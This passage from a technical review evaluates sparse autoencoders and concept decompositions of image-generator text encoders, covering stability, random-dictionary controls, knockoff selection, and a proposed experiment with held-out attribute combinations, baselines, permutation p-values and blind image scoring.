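| Negative amounts | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.235 | 0.862 | 0.524 |
| Angle penalty | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.237 | 0.846 | 0.585 |
| Better encoder | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.191 | 0.807 | 0.356 |

The full version reconstructs the activations best but has the least stable dictionary and the lowest overlap. At least on Pythia, though, its activation sizes agree better between runs than the standard SAE's. The version without the new encoder is more stable than the standard SAE but has slightly higher reconstruction error. So on real activations, neither version has both the lower error and the higher stability that the abstract suggests. Nelson and colleagues accept that stability on real data is still far from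 perfect and suspect that training gets stuck in different solutions.

Their theorem guarantees nearly identical results only under several conditions, including that no two entries always occur together. A prompt family with a fixed template may well break this condition. They also say they cannot claim to recover the true concepts, or expect the stability to hold outside the training distribution.

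Even perfect stability would be weak evidence of real concepts because, as with Conceptor's refits, a bias in the data or the method also repeats from run to run. Two runs can both learn an entry that merges beach and sunset. Principal component analysis usually gives nearly the same axes for two large samples of the same data, even when the concepts don't lie at right angles. In the extreme case, two runs that use the same fixed set of random vectors as their dictionary have an average cosine of exactly 1.

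Instability is a stronger sign, because a direction that disappears in the next run can hardly be part of the only correct description of the model. But the direction may still be meaningful. With a limited number of directions to learn, one run might split "dog" into breeds while another splits "car" into makes, and both could be accurate.

### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, turn the idea of a random dictionary into a control. Skierś and colleagues' random directions in SDXL had no training at all. In these controls, only one part of the SAE is random, and training adapts the rest to it. There are three versions:

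- *Frozen dictionary.* The concept vectors stay at their random starting values, and the encoder learns when to use them.
- *Softly frozen dictionary.* Each concept vector can move, but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting value.
- *Frozen encoder.* Random weights determine what each entry responds to, and training adjusts only the activation threshold and the concept vectors.

Korznikov and colleagues trained these versions and ordinary SAEs on 500 million tokens of web text, using layers 12 and 19 of Gemma-2-2B and one layer of Llama-3-8B. They compared the SAEs on four measures. *Explained variance* is the share of the variation around the mean that the SAE reconstructs. For the *description score*, one language model describes an entry from the texts that activate it most, and another uses the description to predict which new texts will activate it. *Probing* tests how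 well the single best entry detects a topic, language or sentiment. *Editing* tests whether an edit can, for example, make the model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer about which language people speak there.

These are the results for one type of SAE at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three runs:

| Version | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
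| Softly frozen dictionary | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen dictionary | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The softly frozen version also had a description score of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained SAE. Korznikov and colleagues conclude from such results that the controls match trained SAEs and that the usual scores cannot establish that the concepts are meaningful.

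The results do not show that the controls match the trained SAEs. The headline comparison uses the best control for each measure, and no single control comes close on all four. Across the three layers and two types of SAE, the trained version was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. With only three runs per version, the remaining comparisons do not show that the trained and control versions perform equally.

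The softly frozen dictionary's vectors can also align with the true directions much more closely than random vectors do. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the dictionary has practically no chance of containing any given true direction. But a vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its random start can still have a cosine of 0.6 with almost any other direction, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In Gemma-2-2B's activations, which have 2,304 numbers, two random vectors typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The dictionary's good scores are therefore not surprising, even if its vectors never reach the true directions.

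Each measure also tests a different part of the SAE. Probing and the description score depend on when an entry is active, which the encoder determines. In the frozen-dictionary version the encoder is fully trained, so the frozen-encoder version is the proper control for these two measures. Its probing score was 0.638, against 0.5 for guessing, and only about 30% of its entries had a description score above 0.7. Training therefore contributes to an entry's meaning, but random entries get good descriptions often enough that a few well-chosen examples are worthless as evidence.

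For editing, the frozen dictionary matters more, because an edit works through the concept vectors. The editing score averages success at changing the intended fact and success at leaving other facts alone, so making no change at all would earn about 0.5. The frozen dictionary's 0.554 is close to that baseline, compared with 0.720 for the trained one. One control on Llama-3-8B had an explained variance of zero and probing at chance, and still scored 0.485 for editing. The fully trained SAE there scored only 0.527. At layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, every version scored between 0.49 and 0.52. Only at layer 12 do the scores separate good edits from no edits, and there the trained concept vectors are far better than the frozen ones.

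These details weaken the claim that learned dictionaries are no better than random ones, but they support the narrower claim that a good score should be compared with a control. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as criticism of the evaluations, not a verdict on SAEs. They also compared trained and random dictionary entries in CLIP's image encoder by looking at pictures. The trained entries seemed clearer than the random ones at two of four layers and often ambiguous at the other two.

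Their synthetic test also suggests that SAEs tend to miss rare concepts. They built vectors of 100 numbers from 3,200 known directions, some much more common than others. Four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the directions and the best recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered directions were among the most common. If the same holds for text conditioning, a dictionary is more likely to have a usable entry for "dog" than for "sidecar", and the average reconstruction error won't reveal the difference.

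### Limiting false finds with knockoffs

When entries are chosen from thousands by how well they predict a label such as "snow", some will seem related to it by chance. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applies a statistical method called knockoffs, which limits the average share of these chance matches among the selected entries.

The method gives each entry an artificial partner, its knockoff. The knockoffs have the same correlations with one another and with the other entries as the originals have, but the method generates them without looking at the labels. A single classifier then receives all the entries and all the knockoffs. If β is the weight it gives an entry and β̃ the weight it gives the knockoff, the entry's score is

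W = |β| − |β̃|

An irrelevant entry has no advantage over its knockoff, so its score is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of strongly negative scores therefore estimates how many of the strongly positive ones are accidents. To keep the expected share of false finds at or below q, the method selects every entry with a score of at least t, where t is the smallest value that satisfies

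(1 + number of scores ≤ −t) / (number of scores ≥ t) ≤ q

Suppose ten entries have the scores 2.4, 2.1, 1.8, 1.5, 1.3, 0.9, 0.6, −0.2, −0.5 and −1.0, and q is 0.2.

| t | Scores ≥ t | Scores ≤ −t | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4 | 0 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| 1.3 | 5 | 0 | 1/5 = 0.20 |
| 1.0 | 5 | 1 | 2/5 = 0.40 |
| 0.6 | 7 | 1 | 2/7 ≈ 0.29 |

The smallest value that works is 1.3, so the method selects the first five entries. It leaves out the entry at 0.9 because another irrelevant-looking entry reached −1.0. With q at 0.1 it would select nothing, since the ratio can't fall to 0.1 with fewer than ten positive scores.

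Enkhbayar tested the 512 most active entries of an SAE for the small language model Pythia-70M on 4,096 sentences from film reviews, labelled as positive or negative. With q at 0.1, the method selected 129 entries. The guarantee limits the share of false selections to 10% only on average over many repetitions, so more than 13 of these 129 could be false, although the paper suggests at one point that at most 13 are.

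The guarantee also requires knockoffs that imitate the entries accurately. Enkhbayar generates them from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, but SAE entries are often zero. One of the ten highest-scoring entries is zero in 95% of cases, which a Gaussian can't reproduce, so the real error rate could be higher than 10%. The classifier's 77.4% accuracy was measured on its training sentences and can't show whether it is.

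Even with ideal knockoffs, selection shows only that an entry helps to predict the label. A random mixture of activations can do that too, so entries from a frozen encoder could also pass. A rejected entry may represent something unrelated to film reviews or repeat what another entry already provides, so the paper goes too far in describing the 75% of entries that failed as noise or spurious correlations.

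### Looking for concepts that nobody has listed

The best defence of SAEs comes from a position paper, *Position*, in which Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue that the poor results come from tasks where people know the concept in advance, and that SAEs are most useful where they don't. Kantamneni and colleagues, for example, compared classifiers on 113 tasks, such as recognising the names of basketball players, and found that SAE activations gave no advantage over raw ones. Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts and found that simple prompting beat SAEs at both detecting and steering. Results like these led an interpretability team at Google DeepMind to give SAE research a lower priority.

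Peng, Movva and colleagues consider such results unsurprising because an SAE's imperfect reconstruction gives a classifier less information than the original activations. But an SAE can help researchers discover concepts they hadn't thought to look for, which a classifier for basketball players can't do. For example, researchers have used an SAE to find which themes in news headlines predict readers' engagement.

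This is a strong reply because it requires much less of the dictionary. If someone uses an SAE to form the hypothesis that headlines about protest get more clicks, they can test it on new headlines without the SAE. It then hardly matters that another run would have produced a different list, or that many entries are useless.

An SAE could also help find concepts to add to El Harzli and colleagues' list, as Olson and colleagues' SAE did with "neon" and "elderly". Ordinary regression on suitable prompts could then give the vectors for these concepts.

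Most uses of SAEs on image conditioning, however, start from a concept that someone already wants to add or remove. The position paper says simpler methods should often do as well in such cases, though it notes that SAE results on known concepts are improving. Kim and Ghadiyaram's result is consistent with that improvement, since their SAE removed more nudity than an ordinary negative prompt did.

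Under this defence, an SAE only has to suggest concepts, so its success gives no reason to believe that the text encoder divides meaning in the same way. Its suggestions may also favour common concepts, if real encoders resemble Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic data. Even an SAE with a frozen encoder produces some entries with convincing descriptions, so a plausible name is not enough to show that an SAE has discovered a concept.

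## A test design that separates shared structure from overfitting

A moderately sized experiment could answer much of what the published studies leave open, because researchers can compare any predicted embedding with the one the encoder produces. The design below is a proposal, though most of its steps come from published work. It suits a decomposition fitted on a few hundred to a few thousand prompts, such as the one by El Harzli and colleagues.

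### A grid of 256 combinations

Every fitted prompt describes a girl with up to four attributes. Each attribute has three possible values or is absent:

- scarf: red, blue, yellow
- hat: beret, helmet, straw hat
- object: umbrella, suitcase, guitar
- place: on a boat, in a car, on a beach

This gives 12 concepts and 4⁴ = 256 combinations, from "a girl" to "a girl wearing a red scarf and a beret, with a guitar, in a car". Including prompts with absent attributes makes removing a concept well defined. For each number in the embedding, an additive model has only 13 quantities to estimate: a baseline and one effect per concept.

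The method for holding out pairs comes from a study of training generators, *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (Jeong, Uselis and colleagues, 2026). The study arranged two attributes in a ten-by-ten table and removed whole diagonals from the training data, so every value still occurred in training but some pairs did not. This test removes red with boat, blue with car and yellow with beach from the table of scarves and places, and beret with umbrella, helmet with suitcase and straw hat with guitar from the table of hats and objects. Each table has 16 cells, counting absence as a value of each attribute, and keeps 13. So 13 × 13 = 169 combinations contain no held-out pair, and the other 87 contain at least one.

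The design also holds out six triples whose pairs all remain in the fitting data: red–helmet–car, red–beret–beach, blue–straw hat–beach, blue–helmet–boat, yellow–beret–boat and yellow–straw hat–car. Each triple can occur with either of two permitted objects or none, which makes 18 combinations. Of the remaining 151 combinations, 30 go to validation and 121 to fitting, after a check that the 121 still contain every permitted pair.

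| Split | Combinations | Wordings | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting | 121 | 4 | 484 |
| Validation | 30 | the same 4 | 120 |
| Paraphrases | the fitted 121 | 2 new | 242 |
| Word order and length | the fitted 121 | 2 new | 242 |
| Held-out pairs | 87 | the same 4 | 348 |
| Held-out triples | 18 | the same 4 | 72 |
| New subjects, "man" and "dog" | the fitted 121, for each subject | the same 4 | 968 |

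There are 2,476 prompts in total, and a second text encoder also processes them. The four fitted wordings name the attributes in the same order. One paraphrase keeps the attribute words and changes the rest of the sentence. The other also replaces those words with synonyms, such as "scarlet" for "red", to test whether a vector represents the word or the concept. In the next split, one wording starts with the place and ends with the scarf, and the other has about twenty words about camera and lighting before mentioning the girl.

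Most of the fitting prompts add new combinations rather than new wordings of the same ones. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) reports that, for a fixed number of training images, generators handled unseen combinations better when the images covered more combinations than when they gave more examples of each. Fitting a decomposition is a different task, but varied combinations matter there too, as in the hair-and-eyes example.

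Jeong and colleagues found that accuracy on unseen pairs fell as they held out more pairs. Refitting with two diagonals removed from each table would therefore be useful. This leaves 10 × 10 = 100 combinations before the triples and the validation set are removed. If the encoder is close to additive, accuracy should barely fall, because even the smaller fitting set has far more combinations than the 13 unknowns. A sharp drop in accuracy would suggest interactions.

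### Measuring the prediction

The main measure is the centred R² on unseen prompts:

R² = 1 − Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − x̄‖²

Here x is the true embedding of a test prompt, x̂ is its predicted embedding, and x̄ is the mean embedding of the fitting prompts. Both sums run over all test prompts. Perfect predictions score 1, predicting x̄ every time scores 0, and worse predictions score below 0.

Suppose that embeddings have two numbers and the fitting mean is (20, 20).

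| Test prompt | True x | Predicted x̂ | Squared error | Squared distance from the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (23, 20) | (22, 20) | 1 | 9 |
| Second | (17, 21) | (18, 20) | 2 | 10 |
| Third | (20, 19) | (20, 20) | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | | 4 | 20 |

This gives R² = 1 − 4/20 = 0.8. The cosine similarity between prediction and truth is above 0.998 for all three prompts, but the mean alone reaches at least 0.994. The third prediction is exactly the mean, so the decomposition has learned nothing about what sets that prompt apart. This failure isn't visible in the overall R², but reporting R² separately for each concept would reveal it.

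Tests on new subjects or new wordings need a second version of R², which subtracts the test prompts' own mean from x and the predictions' own mean from x̂. Suppose that replacing "girl" with "man" adds (0, 5) to all three true embeddings, while the predictions stay the same. The errors now add up to 79 and the distances from the fitting mean to 95, so the original R² falls to 0.17, even though the decomposition predicts the differences between the prompts as well as before. The second version is still 0.8. The original measures how well the decomposition predicts the embeddings of prompts about men, while the second version ignores errors in their average and tests only the attributes.

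Changes in word order cause a similar problem for a decomposition tied to fixed positions. A second score, computed on the average of a prompt's non-padding token vectors, shows how much of a failure comes from position alone. It can't replace the first score, because averaging barely distinguishes "a red scarf and a blue hat" from "a blue scarf and a red hat".

Interactions can be measured without any decomposition, since the encoder can process the whole grid. For a red scarf on a boat, the interaction is

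I = x(both) − x(scarf only) − x(boat only) + x(neither)

With the embeddings (4, 4), (4, 1), (1, 3) and (1, 1), in that order, I is (0, 1). Its squared length is 1, compared with 18 for the whole change from (1, 1) to (4, 4). Fitting an additive model to all 256 combinations at once gives the corresponding figure for the grid. If that model reaches an R² of 0.9 in one wording, interactions account for 10% of the variation, and no additive decomposition can beat 0.9 on the full grid in that wording. (With fixed token positions, part of this 10% will be words that shift when the scarf is absent.)

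The interactions of the six held-out pairs should be reported separately. Of the 87 test combinations, 78 contain just one held-out pair, so most of a decomposition's R² can come from familiar attributes even if it gets the new pair wrong.

### Simple methods to beat

A good R² means little until much simpler methods have had their turn. The mean embedding scores 0 by definition. The others take a little more work:

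- *The nearest fitted prompt.* For each target, this baseline returns the embedding of the fitted prompt that shares the most attributes with it. Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery*, use a similar baseline, the nearest class from training, for new combinations of digits and colours and of facial attributes.
- *One subtraction.* The vector for "red scarf" is the embedding of "a girl wearing a red scarf" minus that of "a girl". If a fit on 484 prompts does no better than this, the other prompts contributed nothing.
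- *PCA with 12 components.* PCA cannot predict an embedding from a list of attributes. It has to see the embedding first and then compresses it. For a fair comparison, the decomposition's 12 concept vectors should get the same advantage and reproduce each test embedding with freely chosen coefficients. PCA finds the best 12 dimensions for the fitted prompts by construction, so a tie on unseen prompts would be a good result for the decomposition.

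For a dictionary learned without labels, such as an SAE's, the refits and frozen dictionaries described earlier belong on this list too.

### Shuffled labels and the p-value

The last baseline keeps the embeddings but destroys their link to the concepts. The experimenters deal out the 121 attribute lists again at random, with all four wordings of a combination receiving the same list. They refit the decomposition and compute its R² on the held-out pairs, whose labels stay correct. After B such shuffles, of which b score at least as high as the real fit, the p-value is

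p = (1 + b)/(1 + B)

With 999 shuffles, p is 0.001 if none of them matches the real fit and 0.013 if 12 do.

The ones are added because the real order is one of the possible orders. If the labels were meaningless, the real fit would be equally likely to take any of the 1,000 ranks, so it would come first once in 1,000 times. The simpler formula b/B would put that chance at zero. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, show that b/B gives too many false positives. With 20 shuffles and a threshold of 5%, a result passes under b/B when b is 0 or 1, which happens in 2 of 21 cases, or 9.5%, when the labels are meaningless.

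The error grows when researchers test thousands of dictionary entries. With 1,000 shuffles for each of 65,536 irrelevant SAE entries, the simpler formula would give about 65 of them a p-value of exactly zero, and no correction for multiple testing could remove these false positives. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) gives the conditions under which (1 + b)/(1 + B) is exact, including that the shuffles all differ from one another and from the original. Allowing repeats makes the formula slightly too cautious, which hardly matters with 121 lists.

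Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of test on language models in *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*. They took 2,458 sentences from dialogues, labelled with concepts such as "genre" and "location", and averaged the embeddings for each of the 90 concept combinations that occurred. They then left out one combination at a time and predicted its embedding additively from the rest. For SBERT, a sentence encoder, the average cosine similarity between the predicted and actual embeddings was 0.776 with the real labels and 0.487 with shuffled ones. The correct embedding was among the five nearest to the prediction in 59% of cases, compared with 4% after shuffling. With 100 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value was 1/101, so their p < 0.01 is the strongest result they could have obtained.

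Their results also show that even an untrained model can beat shuffled labels. Before the language model BERT was trained, the cosine was 0.9884 with real labels and 0.9882 with shuffled ones, which is a good argument for centring. Yet the correct embedding was already among the nearest five in 44% of cases, compared with 44% to 55% after training. A network with random weights still turns sentences that share words into similar vectors. The proposed experiment should therefore include a copy of the text encoder with random weights. If its R² is as high as the trained encoder's, the additivity comes from shared words and the encoder's architecture, and training has added nothing that this measure can detect.

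*How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?* (2025) attributes additivity to the architecture for a different reason, which is that invented compounds such as "zoodough" are as predictable from their parts as existing ones. But the embedding models it tested were already trained and may have learned how to combine any two words, so an untrained network would test the architecture's role more directly.

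Shuffling whole lists also doesn't show which concepts matter. If the place changes the embedding a lot and the scarf hardly at all, the places alone can produce a small p-value. Shuffling only the scarf labels among prompts with the same place tests the scarves separately. This test is approximate because the held-out triples leave the scarves slightly correlated with the hats.

### Editing images and scoring them blind

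The image test starts from the embedding of a real prompt, such as a girl with a yellow scarf on a boat, and replaces the scarf's colour:

x_edited = x + s · (v_red − v_yellow)

The experimenters use the 30 validation combinations to choose the strength s from a fixed list. They follow a rule written down beforehand, such as picking the strength that gives the highest share of images with the intended change and no other. They also use the validation prompts to decide when to stop training, and they tune the strength of every competing method in the same way. Choosing any of these settings on the test prompts would favour settings that happened to work well on those prompts by chance.

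For each split, 40 edits with ten seeds each are a reasonable size. The generator makes seven versions of every picture from the same seed, using

1. the original prompt,
2. its reconstruction without an edit,
3. the decomposition's edit,
4. the edit from one subtraction,
5. an edit with vectors fitted to shuffled labels,
6. the nearest fitted prompt,
7. the target prompt written in words.

This makes 2,800 images per split. The seventh version is the upper bound for ordinary use, but an edited embedding can exceed it by doing better than the encoder's own, as with the green house.

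Raters see the images in random order without knowing which method made them. They answer one yes-or-no question about the subject and one about each attribute, then compare the picture with the original and note any other changes. An overall quality score would be less useful. Vatsa, Bharati and Singh (2025), in *Right Looks, Wrong Reasons*, criticise existing metrics for favouring images that look plausible over those that meet the request.

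An edit counts as a success only if the image shows both the red scarf and the boat. Averaging over attributes would overstate success, because the nearest fitted prompt usually has three of the four attributes right and would score 75% without showing the requested pair. Generators can also replace a requested combination with a similar one from their training data. In *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (2025), a model that had to draw a new combination, a big blue triangle, drew a big red one like those it was trained on.

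Changing one word in a prompt also alters other parts of the picture, even with the same seed, so the fair standard for unintended change is the seventh version rather than a perfectly preserved original.

Automatic scoring could replace most of the human raters once its accuracy has been checked. Jeong and colleagues tested their classifiers on reconstructions of rendered scenes with known content and found them at least 99.9% accurate. Edited images are harder to score because an edit can work only partly, such as when a scarf comes out half red, so people should still score a sample.

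### Resampling prompts, not images

The ten images of one edit tend to succeed or fail together, which was also a concern in the 50-image test of hair colour. Suppose 320 of 400 images succeed. If the images were independent, the 95% interval around 80% would run from about 76% to 84%. If every edit either always works or always fails, there are only 40 independent results, 32 of them successes, and the interval runs from about 68% to 92%.

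Real data will lie somewhere in between, and resampling by prompt shows where. The experimenters draw 40 prompts at random from the original 40, allowing repeats, and include all ten images for each draw. They compute the success rate, repeat the whole procedure several thousand times, and use the middle 95% of the rates as the interval. Drawing individual images instead would treat the ten seeds for each prompt as independent evidence and make the interval too narrow.

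The same rule applies to p-values, because Phipson and Smyth assume that the observations are independent if there is no effect. To compare two editing methods, the experimenters decide at random for each prompt whether to swap the methods' labels, and apply that decision to all ten seeds.

Even 40 prompts contain only six held-out pairs. If red scarves on boats fail every time, that counts as one failed pair, regardless of how many wordings and seeds are tested. The results should therefore include the success rate for each pair alongside the average, and a claim about new pairs in general would need a larger grid.

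### Is the decomposition or the generator at fault?

The decomposition was fitted without the held-out pairs, but the generator was probably trained on them, since its training data must include many scarves on boats. A dog with a guitar in a car may be new to both. If the edit fails on that combination, the decomposition may have predicted the wrong embedding, or the generator may be unable to draw the scene from any embedding.

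Experiments on small generators show that the second explanation is realistic. Bradley (2025), in *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion*, trained models on rendered scenes with one to three objects and tested whether they could draw more. Two of the models shared an architecture and training images, and both received the position of every object as conditioning. The model that received the positions as a grid could draw up to seven objects, while the one that received them as a list could draw only up to three. Changing the architecture so that each part of the image depended only on nearby positions let the list version draw up to nine. A generator can therefore fail to produce a correct picture even when the conditioning contains everything it needs.

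The evidence is mixed on how much a cleaner conditioning would help. Jeong and colleagues swapped an encoder trained together with the generator for a frozen one that separated the concepts better. Accuracy on unseen pairs barely rose in an older type of generator and rose more in a newer type, where a frozen CLIP encoder helped about as much. Even in the newer type, accuracy still fell as more pairs were missing from training. In *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?*, replacing exact attribute values with CLIP embeddings made generalisation worse, but this is a different comparison, since exact values contain details that a caption leaves out. *ORCA* (2026) argues that in large models the text encoder preserves how concepts combine, but in a form that the generator's training does not teach it to use. None of these findings settles how much cleaner conditioning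 would help a given generator such as Stable Diffusion 3.5, so the experiment has to measure the effect.

The target prompt in words makes this possible. If the generator fails with the encoder's own embedding of "a dog with a guitar in a car", a failed edit says nothing against the decomposition. If the words work and the edit does not, the experimenters can move the predicted embedding x̂ towards the true one in steps,

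x̂ + r · (x − x̂), with r = 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1

and note where the requested scene appears. If it appears only close to r = 1, the decomposition has missed something the generator needs. One more control guards against blaming the decomposition for a fragile generator. The experimenters take the error x − x̂ from a different prompt, scale it to the same length and add it to the true embedding. If the scene disappears then too, the generator tolerates hardly any error of that kind.

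A further check could compare how the words "red scarf" and the decomposition's vector change activations inside the generator. Bradley measures such changes for a concept by running only the first denoising step, recording a layer's activations with the concept in the prompt and with an empty prompt, and averaging the difference over several noise samples. A low similarity between the two changes would suggest that the edit works through a different mechanism from the words.

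Bradley uses these differences for another purpose, to test whether a generator keeps concepts separate. If it keeps them exactly separate, the differences for two separate concepts should be at right angles, but right angles do not prove that the concepts are separate. In SDXL, the average cosine between differences was 0.41 to 0.47 within categories such as animals or art styles, and 0.27 to 0.33 between categories. Concepts from different categories are therefore more separate than concepts from the same category, but their differences are still far from perpendicular.

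SDXL's training data are secret, so outside researchers can't be sure which combinations are new to it. Bradley repeated the analysis on a model trained on a known dataset. That model could draw a cow jumping over a candlestick, although no training image showed one. Running the edits on such a model would show how they behave when a combination is also new to the generator.

### The second text encoder

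Of the three kinds of transfer, refitting the decomposition to the second encoder's embeddings tests only the method. Comparing the cosines between concept vectors tests whether the concepts match, without requiring a translation between the two encoders. Each encoder gives 12 concept vectors and therefore 66 pairwise cosines. If "boat" is closer to "beach" than to "car" in one encoder, it should be in the other too. The correlation between the two lists of cosines measures this agreement.

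Colours will resemble other colours in any encoder, so the shuffled control should exchange names only within a group, for example "red" with "blue". There are 6⁴ = 1,296 ways to do this, few enough to try them all, and the smallest possible p-value is 1/1,296. A high correlation would mean the two encoders relate these concepts in similar ways, but it would not show that either generator uses them.

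### From results to conclusions

| Result | Conclusion | What the test cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|
| R² no better than with shuffled labels | No evidence of concept structure | A weak effect that 121 combinations are too few to detect |
| Better than shuffled labels, but no better than an encoder with random weights | The fit reflects shared words and the architecture | Learned structure that R² misses but the generator uses |
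| Good on held-out pairs, poor on paraphrases or new word order | Dependence on the template | Stable concepts in shifted positions, if the averaged token vectors still score well |
| Good on paraphrases, poor on held-out pairs or triples | The concept vectors are stable, but the encoder's interactions are large | Six unusual pairs or triples |
| Good on "girl", poor on "man" and "dog" even after centring on their own means | The vectors describe attributes of girls | General vectors that a fit on several subjects would find |
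| Good prediction, poor edits, and the target prompt in words works | Correlation without control | A generator that tolerates hardly any error, unless the borrowed-error control excludes it |
| Edits fail, and so does the target prompt in words | The encoder or the generator fails, so there is no verdict on the edits | A bad decomposition as well |
| Poor prediction, good edits | A useful control, but not a description of the encoder | Good prediction of the few dimensions that the generator reads |
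| A refit works in the second encoder, but the cosines do not match | The method carries over, not the structure | Matching concepts that 12 examples are too few to reveal |
| Good on every split and in the images | Shared structure within this grid that people can use for editing | A different dictionary that does equally well, or failure on attributes outside the grid |
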